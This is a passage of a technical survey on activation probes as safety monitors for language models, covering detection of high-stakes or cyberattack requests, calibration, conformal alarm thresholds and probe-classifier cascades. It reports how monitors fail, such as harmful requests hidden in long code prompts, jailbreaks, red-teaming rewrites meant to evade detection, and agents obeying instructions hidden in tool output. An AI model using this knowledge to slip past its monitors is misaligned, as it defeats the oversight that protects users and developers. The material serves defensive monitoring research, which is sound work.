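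All the initial training data were synthetic. GPT-4o first invented high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous messages and those that a bag-of-words classifier could sort by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". They tested the probes on six outside datasets, which included conversations with an assistant, dialogues involving software tools, medical records and posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and McKenzie and colleagues again removed the ambiguous ones, so the test was probably easier than real traffic.

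The attention probe, the mean, and a softmax rule that gives higher-scoring tokens more weight did best, with little difference between them. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best methods only on a dataset of medical dialogues, where McKenzie and colleagues suspect that specific words determine the stakes. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the outside datasets, comparable to language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task. Larger prompted models did better.

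At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model baseline detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if false alarms directly affected users. However, they estimate that the attention probe needs only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter classifier. They therefore propose using probes as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a larger model.

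Four of the six datasets had a separate development portion, which McKenzie and colleagues used to test whether a few examples from the intended setting would help. They continued training a probe, already trained on the synthetic data, on a small sample that was half high-stakes and half low-stakes. As few as 32 examples improved the average AUROC, and with more examples the probe scored higher than the best prompted language model. Training on the synthetic data first still helped with 256 examples. But they did not fine-tune the language-model baselines on the same examples, so the result doesn't show that probes make better use of them.

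The probes also remained somewhat dependent on individual words. One flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

A request for help with a cyberattack can take up one sentence in a prompt that is otherwise ordinary code. Kramár and colleagues built probes for such requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from a layer halfway through the model. They left several kinds of data out of training on purpose:

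| Data | Training | Choosing thresholds and seeds | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attack requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Conversations that turn into attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts, harmless and harmful | no | no | yes |
| Jailbreaks and automated red teaming | no | no | yes |

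Jailbreaks are prompts altered to get around a model's safeguards. In the automated red teaming, another model rewrote attack requests to evade detection. No prompt appeared in more than one split. Among the ordinary requests, coding requests appeared only in the test set and other requests only in the validation set. The training set had 3,175 examples, and only 41 of them were attacks spread over several turns.

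The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues made both kinds of long prompt by combining a short request with large amounts of public code. The results on them, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 |
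| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.14 |
| Selected probe | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41 | 0.2 |

As in the worked example, the mean and ordinary attention missed the harmful request among the surrounding code, while the rules based on a maximum detected it but flagged many more harmless prompts. The attention probe flagged no harmless prompts in these results and missed most of the attacks, although Kramár and colleagues at one point describe its problem as flagging too much.

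The selected probe combines attention with rolling means. Each of its ten heads computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then keeps the highest:

$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

A harmful token now shares weight with only nine others, regardless of prompt length. Kramár and colleagues chose this design after comparing probes on the test data, so its scores may be slightly too high.

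Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to build a system to move them in and out during training.

### Probes against language models on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared classifiers across all the test data by combining nine error rates into one weighted error. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic. According to the paper's text, a version of the selected probe that uses the MultiMax rule at test time outperforms all the language-model classifiers. In the results table, however, that version had an error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%).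 It beat only Flash Lite (3.71%). The selected probe itself had an error of 2.64%.

The ranking depends on the weights. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which put the selected probe's error at 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But the thresholds that minimised this error let many attacks through. The selected probe missed 69.61% of the red-teaming prompts, so the team raised the weight to 5. The probe then missed 42.46% of those prompts, 26.25% of the attacks spread over several turns and 2.41% of the known jailbreaks. Flash missed fewer of the red-teaming prompts (20.65%) and multi-turn attacks (13.51%), but more of the known jailbreaks (8.74%).

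Training each probe design from 100 random starting points (seeds) and keeping the one that did best on the validation data lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed, though by only 0.3 points for the typical design. Changing the design lowered the error more, from 6.4% for the linear probe that used the mean to 2.5% for the best design, both with median seeds.

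Part of that gap may come from how the team trained its linear probes. On twelve simpler datasets with no shift between training and test data, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Attention probes reached 0.975 on these datasets, a smaller lead over logistic regression than over the team's own linear probe. Better tuning could hardly have fixed the linear mean probe's problem on long prompts, where a few harmful tokens barely change the average.

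The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The final design records the highest and lowest value of each learned feature across all tokens, and had a weighted error of 2.53%. The probe trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to score the designs, so this probe's low error on long prompts is weaker evidence of generalisation than the selected probe's.

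### Reading an answer as the model writes it

The Gemini probes monitor only the user's input. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also monitored the model's answer. Their system has to classify the answer at every token so that it can stop a harmful one partway through. Their linear probes can combine activations from several layers.

The labels make this difficult, because each one covers a whole exchange. If an answer turns harmful at token 500, its first 499 tokens may be entirely innocent, yet they carry the same "harmful" label. Cunningham and colleagues weight the training loss towards the tokens that matter most for the label, so the probe can learn to call the opening of such an answer harmless. They also average the score over the latest $M$ tokens during training:

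$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}(w\cdot h_{t-k} + b)$$

This stops one token with an unusually high score from flagging the entire exchange, as the rolling mean did in the worked example.

In the final system, a larger classifier checks what the probe flags. In a trial that ran alongside the existing service, this system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An earlier Anthropic system without probes had refused 0.38%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found no single method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the probe would do by itself.

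### The same probe on different settings

Monitors must also tolerate small numerical changes in the activations. A server processes several requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because computers round after each step, the order affects the result. For example, with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each sum of 1,004 rounds down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

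In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much batch size and numerical format affect probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 linear and MLP probes to detect spam or the sentiment of film reviews, then ran each with other settings. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, and accuracy moved by at most 0.47 percentage points. In the 32-bit format, varying the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

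Probes that read the model's answer were less stable, mainly because the answer changed. A tiny numerical difference can make the model choose another word, and every later word may then differ. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the twentieth generated token in 25% of texts. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated texts differed, and in at most 0.15% where they matched. Overall accuracy does not reflect much of this change, because a verdict that goes from right to wrong can cancel one that goes from wrong to right. Khatri found that changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

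Gemma 3 4B produced activations too large for another 16-bit format, float16, so Khatri had to exclude those runs. His probes also read one token at a time from inputs cut to 128 tokens, so his results do not cover long conversations or probes that take the maximum over many tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues' accidental change of precision did far more damage than Khatri's results would predict, so a developer has reason to test a probe at the settings it will run on.

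### Training with few examples of the behaviour

A developer may have millions of harmless conversations but only a few confirmed cases of the behaviour a monitor should catch. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2025 workshop paper, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) compared using all the negative examples with using only as many as there are positive ones. They used spam emails on Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negative examples, and dishonest answers on Llama 3.3 70B, with 340.

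The difference-of-means probe shows why extra negatives should help. If the activations vary by $\sigma^2$ along some direction within each class, the estimated difference between the class means along that direction has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

With five examples of each class, this is $0.4\,\sigma^2$. Using 1,750 negatives reduces it to about $0.2\,\sigma^2$, but adding more cannot reduce it below that, because the error from having only five positives remains.

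With one to ten positive examples, using all the negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These averages cover only the five probes with the highest AUROC. When the spam probes were applied to text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 with one to ten positives and slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate.

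Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using ten or twenty times as many positives made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the synthetic emails, some of which were very similar. These results don't fully support the word "reliable" in the paper's title, because spam is an easy concept for a language model and a rare form of misconduct may not be.

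### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the probes the two companies built for this in 2025. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

This monitor has to locate the personal data in a message, not just detect that there is some, so it classifies every token and needs no aggregation rule. It splits each message into overlapping pieces of 128 tokens and runs them through Llama 3.1 8B, which is used only for its activations. Unlike the Gemini probes, this monitor therefore requires running an extra model alongside the main one for each message.

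For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes entirely on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. Probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder generalized better to the real messages than probes on the original activations, including attention probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no consistent advantage for such features across 113 datasets. Goodfire suggests possible reasons for the difference, including a larger gap between training and test data, the classification of single tokens, and the Japanese text. On English alone, the sparse-autoencoder probes had no advantage. Both kinds of probe used nonlinear classifiers built from many decision trees, so this was not a comparison of linear probes.

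The chosen probe had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data itself. Part of the gap may come from the probe's training on labelled examples, as in Choo and colleagues' comparison of probes with a model's own answers. Prompted GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 had accuracy similar to the probe's, but Goodfire estimates that they cost 10 and 500 times as much, respectively.

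A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text model considerably smaller than Llama, found as many of the personal details as the probe did when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches also counted. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. But it argues that once the extra model is running, a company can add a probe for each new kind of data at almost no further cost, without changing how the existing probes behave.

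## Calibration: turning probe scores into probabilities and alarm thresholds

AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores. If we divide every score by ten in the earlier example of four harmful and five harmless requests, the order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.85. But the highest score is now 0.09, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, and anyone who reads the scores as probabilities would conclude that all nine requests are probably harmless. Besides a good ranking, a monitor therefore needs either calibrated probabilities, which match observed frequencies, or a threshold that keeps false alarms within a known limit.

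### Measuring calibration

Suppose a probe gives only three different outputs on 100 texts:

| Probe's output | Texts | Positive texts | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the outputs into bins and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\big|$$

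Here $n_b$ is the number of texts in bin $b$, $\bar y_b$ is the share of them that are positive, and $\bar p_b$ is the probe's average output. With one bin per row, the ECE is $0.5\times0 + 0.3\times0.2 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.10$.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between output and label:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (p_i-y_i)^2$$

For the table it is 0.179. If a text has a true chance $q$ of being positive, an output of $p$ has an expected squared error of

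$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $p=q$, so the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Replacing each output in the table with the observed share would lower the score to 0.159. The rest of the error remains because the probe gives the same output to positive and negative texts.

A low ECE is not evidence that a probe detects anything, because a probe that ignored the activations and always output 0.31, the overall share of positives, would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.214, worse than the original probe's.

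Binning can also hide large errors. Suppose half the texts in a bin get 0.45 and are all positive, while the other half get 0.55 and are all negative. The average output and the observed share are both 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, yet every output is off by 0.55. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but each would contain fewer texts, so its observed share would tend to differ more from its average output by chance. If ten texts each have a 50% chance of being positive and a probe correctly gives them all 0.5, the observed share will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. The ECE uses absolute values, so these chance differences can't cancel between bins.

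The problem goes deeper than the choice of bins. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, show that no method can reliably estimate the exact, unbinned error for continuous outputs without assumptions about the data. They propose cutoff calibration error instead, which checks every interval $I$ of outputs and reports the worst:

$$\sup_I \Big|\mathbb E\big[(y-p)\,\mathbf 1\{p\in I\}\big]\Big|$$

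In the example, an interval that contains 0.45 but not 0.55 has an error of $0.5\times0.55 = 0.275$, so the mistake is now visible. This measure can be estimated from data, and it suits monitors that act when the output exceeds a threshold. If it is small, acting on the outputs as if they were true probabilities gives an expected loss only slightly higher than that of the best rule that never treats a higher output as safer.

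### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Developers can correct a miscalibrated probe without retraining it, by fitting a function from scores to probabilities on separate labelled examples. Let $s$ be the probe's score before the sigmoid. Temperature scaling fits one number, $T$, and Platt scaling fits two, $a$ and $c$:

$$\hat p = \sigma(s/T), \qquad \hat p = \sigma(as+c)$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. Applying Platt scaling to a linear probe produces another linear probe, since $a(w\cdot h+b)+c = (aw)\cdot h + (ab+c)$. The scaling therefore adds no computation when the monitor runs.

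Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the examples by score, starts from their labels, and replaces neighbours with their average wherever a value is higher than the next one. If four examples in order of score have the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compares the three methods on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The study calibrates the confidence a model states with its answer rather than a probe's output, but the mathematics is the same for any score. Each model answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving 22 model-test pairs. Shen fitted each correction on 200 questions.

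Temperature scaling can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly but was nearly always confident, with an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature lowered the ECE to 0.262, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.245 for temperature scaling, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. This limit affected eight of the 22 pairs.

The results don't support Shen's claim that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved every pair and always beat temperature scaling. For Qwen2.5 14B on the science questions, Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.023 to 0.033, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.028. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six pairs.

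Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keep the order of the scores, so AUROC and the choice of thresholds stay the same. Isotonic regression gives some different scores the same probability. In Shen's study, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, so no threshold could separate the examples.

Order-preserving corrections such as Platt scaling can't make a weak score more informative. The AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.468 to 0.655. Gemma 3 1B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.516 on the science questions, so it was still nearly useless for finding errors after Platt scaling had made it well calibrated.

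Isotonic regression has a calibration guarantee that Platt scaling lacks, but relying on it can take far more data. Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression's cutoff calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ labelled examples, whatever the distribution. By their formula, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 500,000 labels. The bound is pessimistic, since isotonic regression did about as well as Platt scaling with Shen's 200 labels. Rossellini and colleagues also give an example where Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no curve of its form fits the true frequencies.

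### Rare positives

Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but the behaviour a monitor looks for may be rare. If $\pi$ is the share of positives in the training data and $\pi'$ the share in use, Bayes' rule gives the correction in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a probe trained on balanced data gives a request a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If one request in 1,000 is positive, the corrected odds are $19\times\frac{1}{999}\approx0.019$, and the corrected probability is about 1.9%. The probe would have to output 0.999 for the corrected probability to reach 50%. For a logistic probe, the correction just subtracts 6.9 from the constant $b$, so the ranking of requests doesn't change.

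The correction assumes that the probe was calibrated on the balanced data and that only the proportions of positive and negative requests differ in use, so requests in each class must still look like the training examples of that class. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this assumption on the stated confidence of judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. When they simulated a change in the proportions alone, correcting for the true new rate lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173, and correcting for a rate estimated from unlabelled scores lowered it to 0.214. But when the judges moved to a different kind of task, such as from mathematics to summaries, correcting for the estimated rate made the original scores worse in 49% of cases, because much more than the proportions had changed.

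When positive cases are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor has a low false positive rate. If one case in 10,000 is positive, a monitor that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives will produce 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million cases, so only 0.9% of its alarms will be true. For half the alarms to be true while still catching 90% of positives, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000. Recalibration can show how likely each alarm is to be false, but reducing false alarms without missing more positives requires a probe that separates the classes better.

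### Moving a calibrated score to new data

A correction fitted on one kind of text may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab's main experiment covered eight judges and eight kinds of task, which gives 448 moves from an old task to a new one. They fitted each correction on 24 labelled examples from the old task or 16 from the new one:

| Correction | Labels from | Average Brier score on the new task | Moves where it did harm |
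|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | old task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | old task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | old task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab conclude that a few labels from the new task are best used to fit a new temperature. However, temperature scaling with old labels did almost as well, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely. With so few examples, Platt scaling often fitted chance patterns. In a fifth of the fits on old data, its slope fell almost to zero, so the output hardly depended on the judge's score.

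Even the best average score, 0.243, is barely better than the 0.25 that a constant output of 0.5 would get. Most of the improvement therefore came from making overconfident judges less confident, which is what a high temperature does. A probe with a more informative score might gain more from the extra parameter in Platt scaling, which made the medical probes of Mishra and colleagues much better calibrated.

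Unlabelled data can't replace labels without further assumptions. Suppose every text in the new setting gets the same score, and the true share of positives is either 25% or 75%. Both possibilities produce identical unlabelled data, so a method that uses only this data must give the same probability in both cases. That probability will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

### Probes for correctness and uncertainty

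Some probes predict whether a language model's answer will be correct. Lugoloobi and colleagues judged theirs by how well the probes ranked problems, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs a probability. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the probability that a particular answer is correct from how often the model would be correct over many attempts.

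If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 is exactly right, but its expected Brier score against a single answer is still $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. Yang and colleagues remove this unavoidable error by comparing the forecast with the model's success rate, which they estimate from 100 answers per question.

Their linear probe averages the activations at the last token of the question across all layers, so it makes its forecast before the model starts to answer. They compared it with the confidence the model states in words, and with the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether it can answer the question. They also recalibrated both alternatives with isotonic regression. These four rows, chosen from 21 combinations of model and dataset, show how much the comparison varies (Brier scores, lower is better):

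| Model and dataset | Stated confidence | After isotonic regression | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, trivia | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3 8B, competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3 8B, difficult factual questions | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.097 |

The probe had the lowest error on all seven datasets with Olmo, on five with Qwen and on none with GPT-OSS-20B. In the third row, stated confidence did slightly better than the probe after recalibration. Qwen was far too confident on difficult factual questions, and a probe trained on labelled answers learns how rarely the model gets such questions right. The study's main baseline, a random number between 0 and 1, is easy to beat. Always predicting the average success rate would have been a stricter baseline for testing whether the probe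 distinguishes one question from another.

The probe takes less computation than generating a single token, and it can also predict the benefit of repeated attempts. If a model succeeds with probability $\mu$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-\mu)^k$. Yang and colleagues used the probe's estimate of $\mu$ for Qwen3 8B to predict success within 64 attempts on each of 500 mathematics problems, with a mean squared error of 0.013. Estimating $\mu$ from one real attempt gave an error of 0.154, because after a single failure the estimate is zero, and so is the predicted chance of success in any number of attempts.

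Probes can also make forecasts while the model is working on the problem. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) interrupted models during mathematics problems and had them ask a question about their own reasoning. A probe then used the activations before and after the question to predict how often the model would reach the right answer. Its Brier score was 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Larger models also make fewer mistakes, which lowers the Brier score of even a constant forecast, so the difference doesn't show that their activations are more informative. Acting on the forecasts didn't help. When a low forecast triggered an answer from a second copy of the model, that answer was as likely to spoil correct reasoning as to fix mistakes.

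The choice of tokens affects how well probes measure uncertainty, as it does for other properties. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) reports better results from the activations of the generated answer alone than from an average that also includes the question's tokens.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses a linear probe to predict whether an LLM judge's choice between two answers is correct. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token, after the judge has given its reasoning and its choice. It is trained to minimise the Brier score directly, at a layer chosen on validation data. The prompt also asks the judge to describe its uncertainty in words before giving the verdict. This gives the probe more information, but its score may then partly repeat what the judge has already written. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the judge's explanation would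 show how much the activations add.

### When moving one threshold is enough

A model's answer also depends on a threshold. When a model has to reply "YES" or "NO", it gives each word a score. The difference between the two scores, called the margin, is a weighted sum of the final activation's components. If the model always chooses the higher-scoring word, the margin acts like a linear probe whose weights and threshold come from the model. Someone comparing a probe with the model's answers can therefore confuse a bad ranking with a badly placed threshold.

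In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, and each of the others had one change that made it wrong. The model replied "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on kinds of argument absent from its training data, was 89.8% accurate and had an AUROC of 0.964.

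Most of the 40-point accuracy gap between the model's answers and the probe came from a poorly placed threshold, although it could look like information missing from the model's output. The margin already had an AUROC of 0.887. It was above zero for every conclusion, but tended to be higher for valid ones. Villuri and colleagues raised the threshold from zero to about 2.93, a value they chose using other kinds of argument. This increased accuracy to 81.0%, recovering 31 of the 40 percentage points. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

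Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9% although the ranking hardly improved. In larger models, the probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by only 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion.

A new threshold doesn't always help. When "A" and "B" replaced "YES" and "NO", the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, meaning it ranked the conclusions in almost exactly the wrong order, which no threshold can correct. On a task about short paths through a grid, where the wording gave no clue to the answer, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe reached 0.704, so some information in the activations isn't reflected in the answer. The best threshold also depended on the question's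 phrasing.

The probe's score on the logic task also overstates how well the model reasons. When the premises were removed from the inputs, a probe on the activations still had an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible on their own.

Choo and colleagues compared their probes with a model's written answers, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of the gap they found. Researchers who claim that a model has more knowledge than its answers show should instead compare the probe with the model's recentred margin.

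### Conformal thresholds

A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't need probabilities. Conformal methods set a threshold that limits the false positive rate even if the probe is badly calibrated. The threshold $T_r$ is the $r$-th highest score among $m$ harmless cases that were not used to train the probe, and the monitor flags a new case only if its score is above $T_r$.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new harmless cases is equally likely. A new harmless case then has the same chance of taking each of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, and it exceeds $T_r$ only if it takes one of the top $r$:

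$$P(s_{\text{new}} > T_r) \le \frac{r}{m+1}$$

With 99 harmless cases, flagging everything above the fifth-highest score gives a false positive rate of at most 5%. With 19, flagging everything above the highest score gives the same limit.

This limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, and the false positive rate for a particular threshold can be much higher. With 19 cases, there is a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) that all of them score below the true 95th percentile, in which case the threshold is too low and the false positive rate exceeds 5%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a stricter rule that keeps the rate within the limit with 95% confidence. For a limit of 5%, the number of independent harmless cases $m$ must satisfy $0.95^m \le 0.05$, which requires at least 59. For the rate of 0.009% in the earlier example, it would take about 33,000.

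The guarantee limits only the rate of false alarms, so a monitor that never flags anything satisfies it. The limit applies to the average over all harmless cases, so one group of users could still receive most of the false alarms.

The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. Suppose a company sets its threshold on ordinary coding questions and then gains many customers who work in computer security. Their harmless questions resemble attacks and score higher, so they are more likely than the old ones to exceed the threshold. In Shen's study of stated confidence, thresholds were chosen to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20% on the science questions. On the other test, the error rate exceeded that limit for all five models tested, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

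### Do activations improve alarms?

Gao used such thresholds to test whether activations help a monitor that already has the text. An ideal classifier would gain nothing from activations, by the data-processing argument, but they may be easier than text for a real classifier to use.

The four tests asked monitors to detect high-stakes messages and to predict three things before they happened: a refusal by Llama 3.2 3B, an agent's obedience to a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, and the failure of a browser agent's task. Gao set a false-alarm limit of 5% and compared monitors that used only visible text with monitors that also used activations:

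| Target | AUROC, text | AUROC, text and activations | Caught, text | Caught, text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes message | 0.940 | 0.957 | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Refusal | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Obeying a hidden instruction | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Failed browser task | 0.850 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations helped with high-stakes messages and refusals but brought no reliable gain for hidden instructions. The gain on high-stakes messages was easier to achieve because the text monitor used only features of the wording. The text monitors for refusals and hidden instructions also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters, so the gain on refusals is stronger evidence that activations help. The browser test had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set any threshold under Gao's rule, so the monitors raised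 no alarms.

AUROC can be a poor guide to how many cases a probe catches. On high-stakes messages, adding activations raised the AUROC by only 0.017 but raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. A probe that averaged activations over the agent's whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting obedience to a hidden instruction, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit.

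That AUROC treats every attempt separately, while the alarm rates treat ten attempts at the same task as one case, so a false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the whole case. If each safe attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten of them would produce at least one 40% of the time. Taking the maximum over many tokens is unreliable for the same reason. Before choosing the threshold, a developer therefore needs to decide whether the limit on false alarms applies to a token, an attempt or a whole task.

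The guarantee on false alarms failed in the agent test. With a limit of 10%, the activation monitor's threshold should have kept false alarms below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test data, the monitor wrongly flagged 14 of 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate this high would have been about 0.2%. The two sets had the same agent, probe and type of attack, but different tasks.

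## Cascades: using a probe to decide when to run a larger classifier

A language-model classifier often makes fewer mistakes than a probe but takes far more compute to run. In a cascade, the probe scores every case, and the larger classifier runs only on the cases the probe escalates.

Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to an object detector that Viola and Jones published in 2001. Its first layer used little computation to reject the vast majority of negative examples, which left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. Monitoring has a similar imbalance, since almost all requests to a language model are harmless.

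### Two rules for escalating

Under one rule, the probe clears any case that scores below a threshold, and the larger classifier decides the rest. The threshold can be low because a false alarm from the probe uses some computation but doesn't block a user. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a related design, in which a fast model checks whether a text is about biology before a more compute-intensive model examines it.

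The other rule escalates cases where the probe is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues write it with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1\\ \text{the classifier's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, a request that scores 0.1 passes, one that scores 0.5 goes to the classifier, and one that scores 0.95 counts as harmful without going to the classifier.

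The upper threshold avoids running the larger classifier on obvious positives, but it also leaves the probe's most confident false alarms uncorrected. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, very few requests will score above 0.9, so checking them all would take little compute. The upper threshold is more useful where positives are common or the probe's high scores are very reliable.

### Cost and missed cases

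If the probe costs $c_p$ per case, the classifier costs $c_L$, and the probe escalates a share $e$ of cases, the expected cost per case is

$$C = c_p + e\,c_L$$

The probe's own cost hardly matters. Even if it escalates only 5% of cases, the classifier accounts for over 99% of the total cost.

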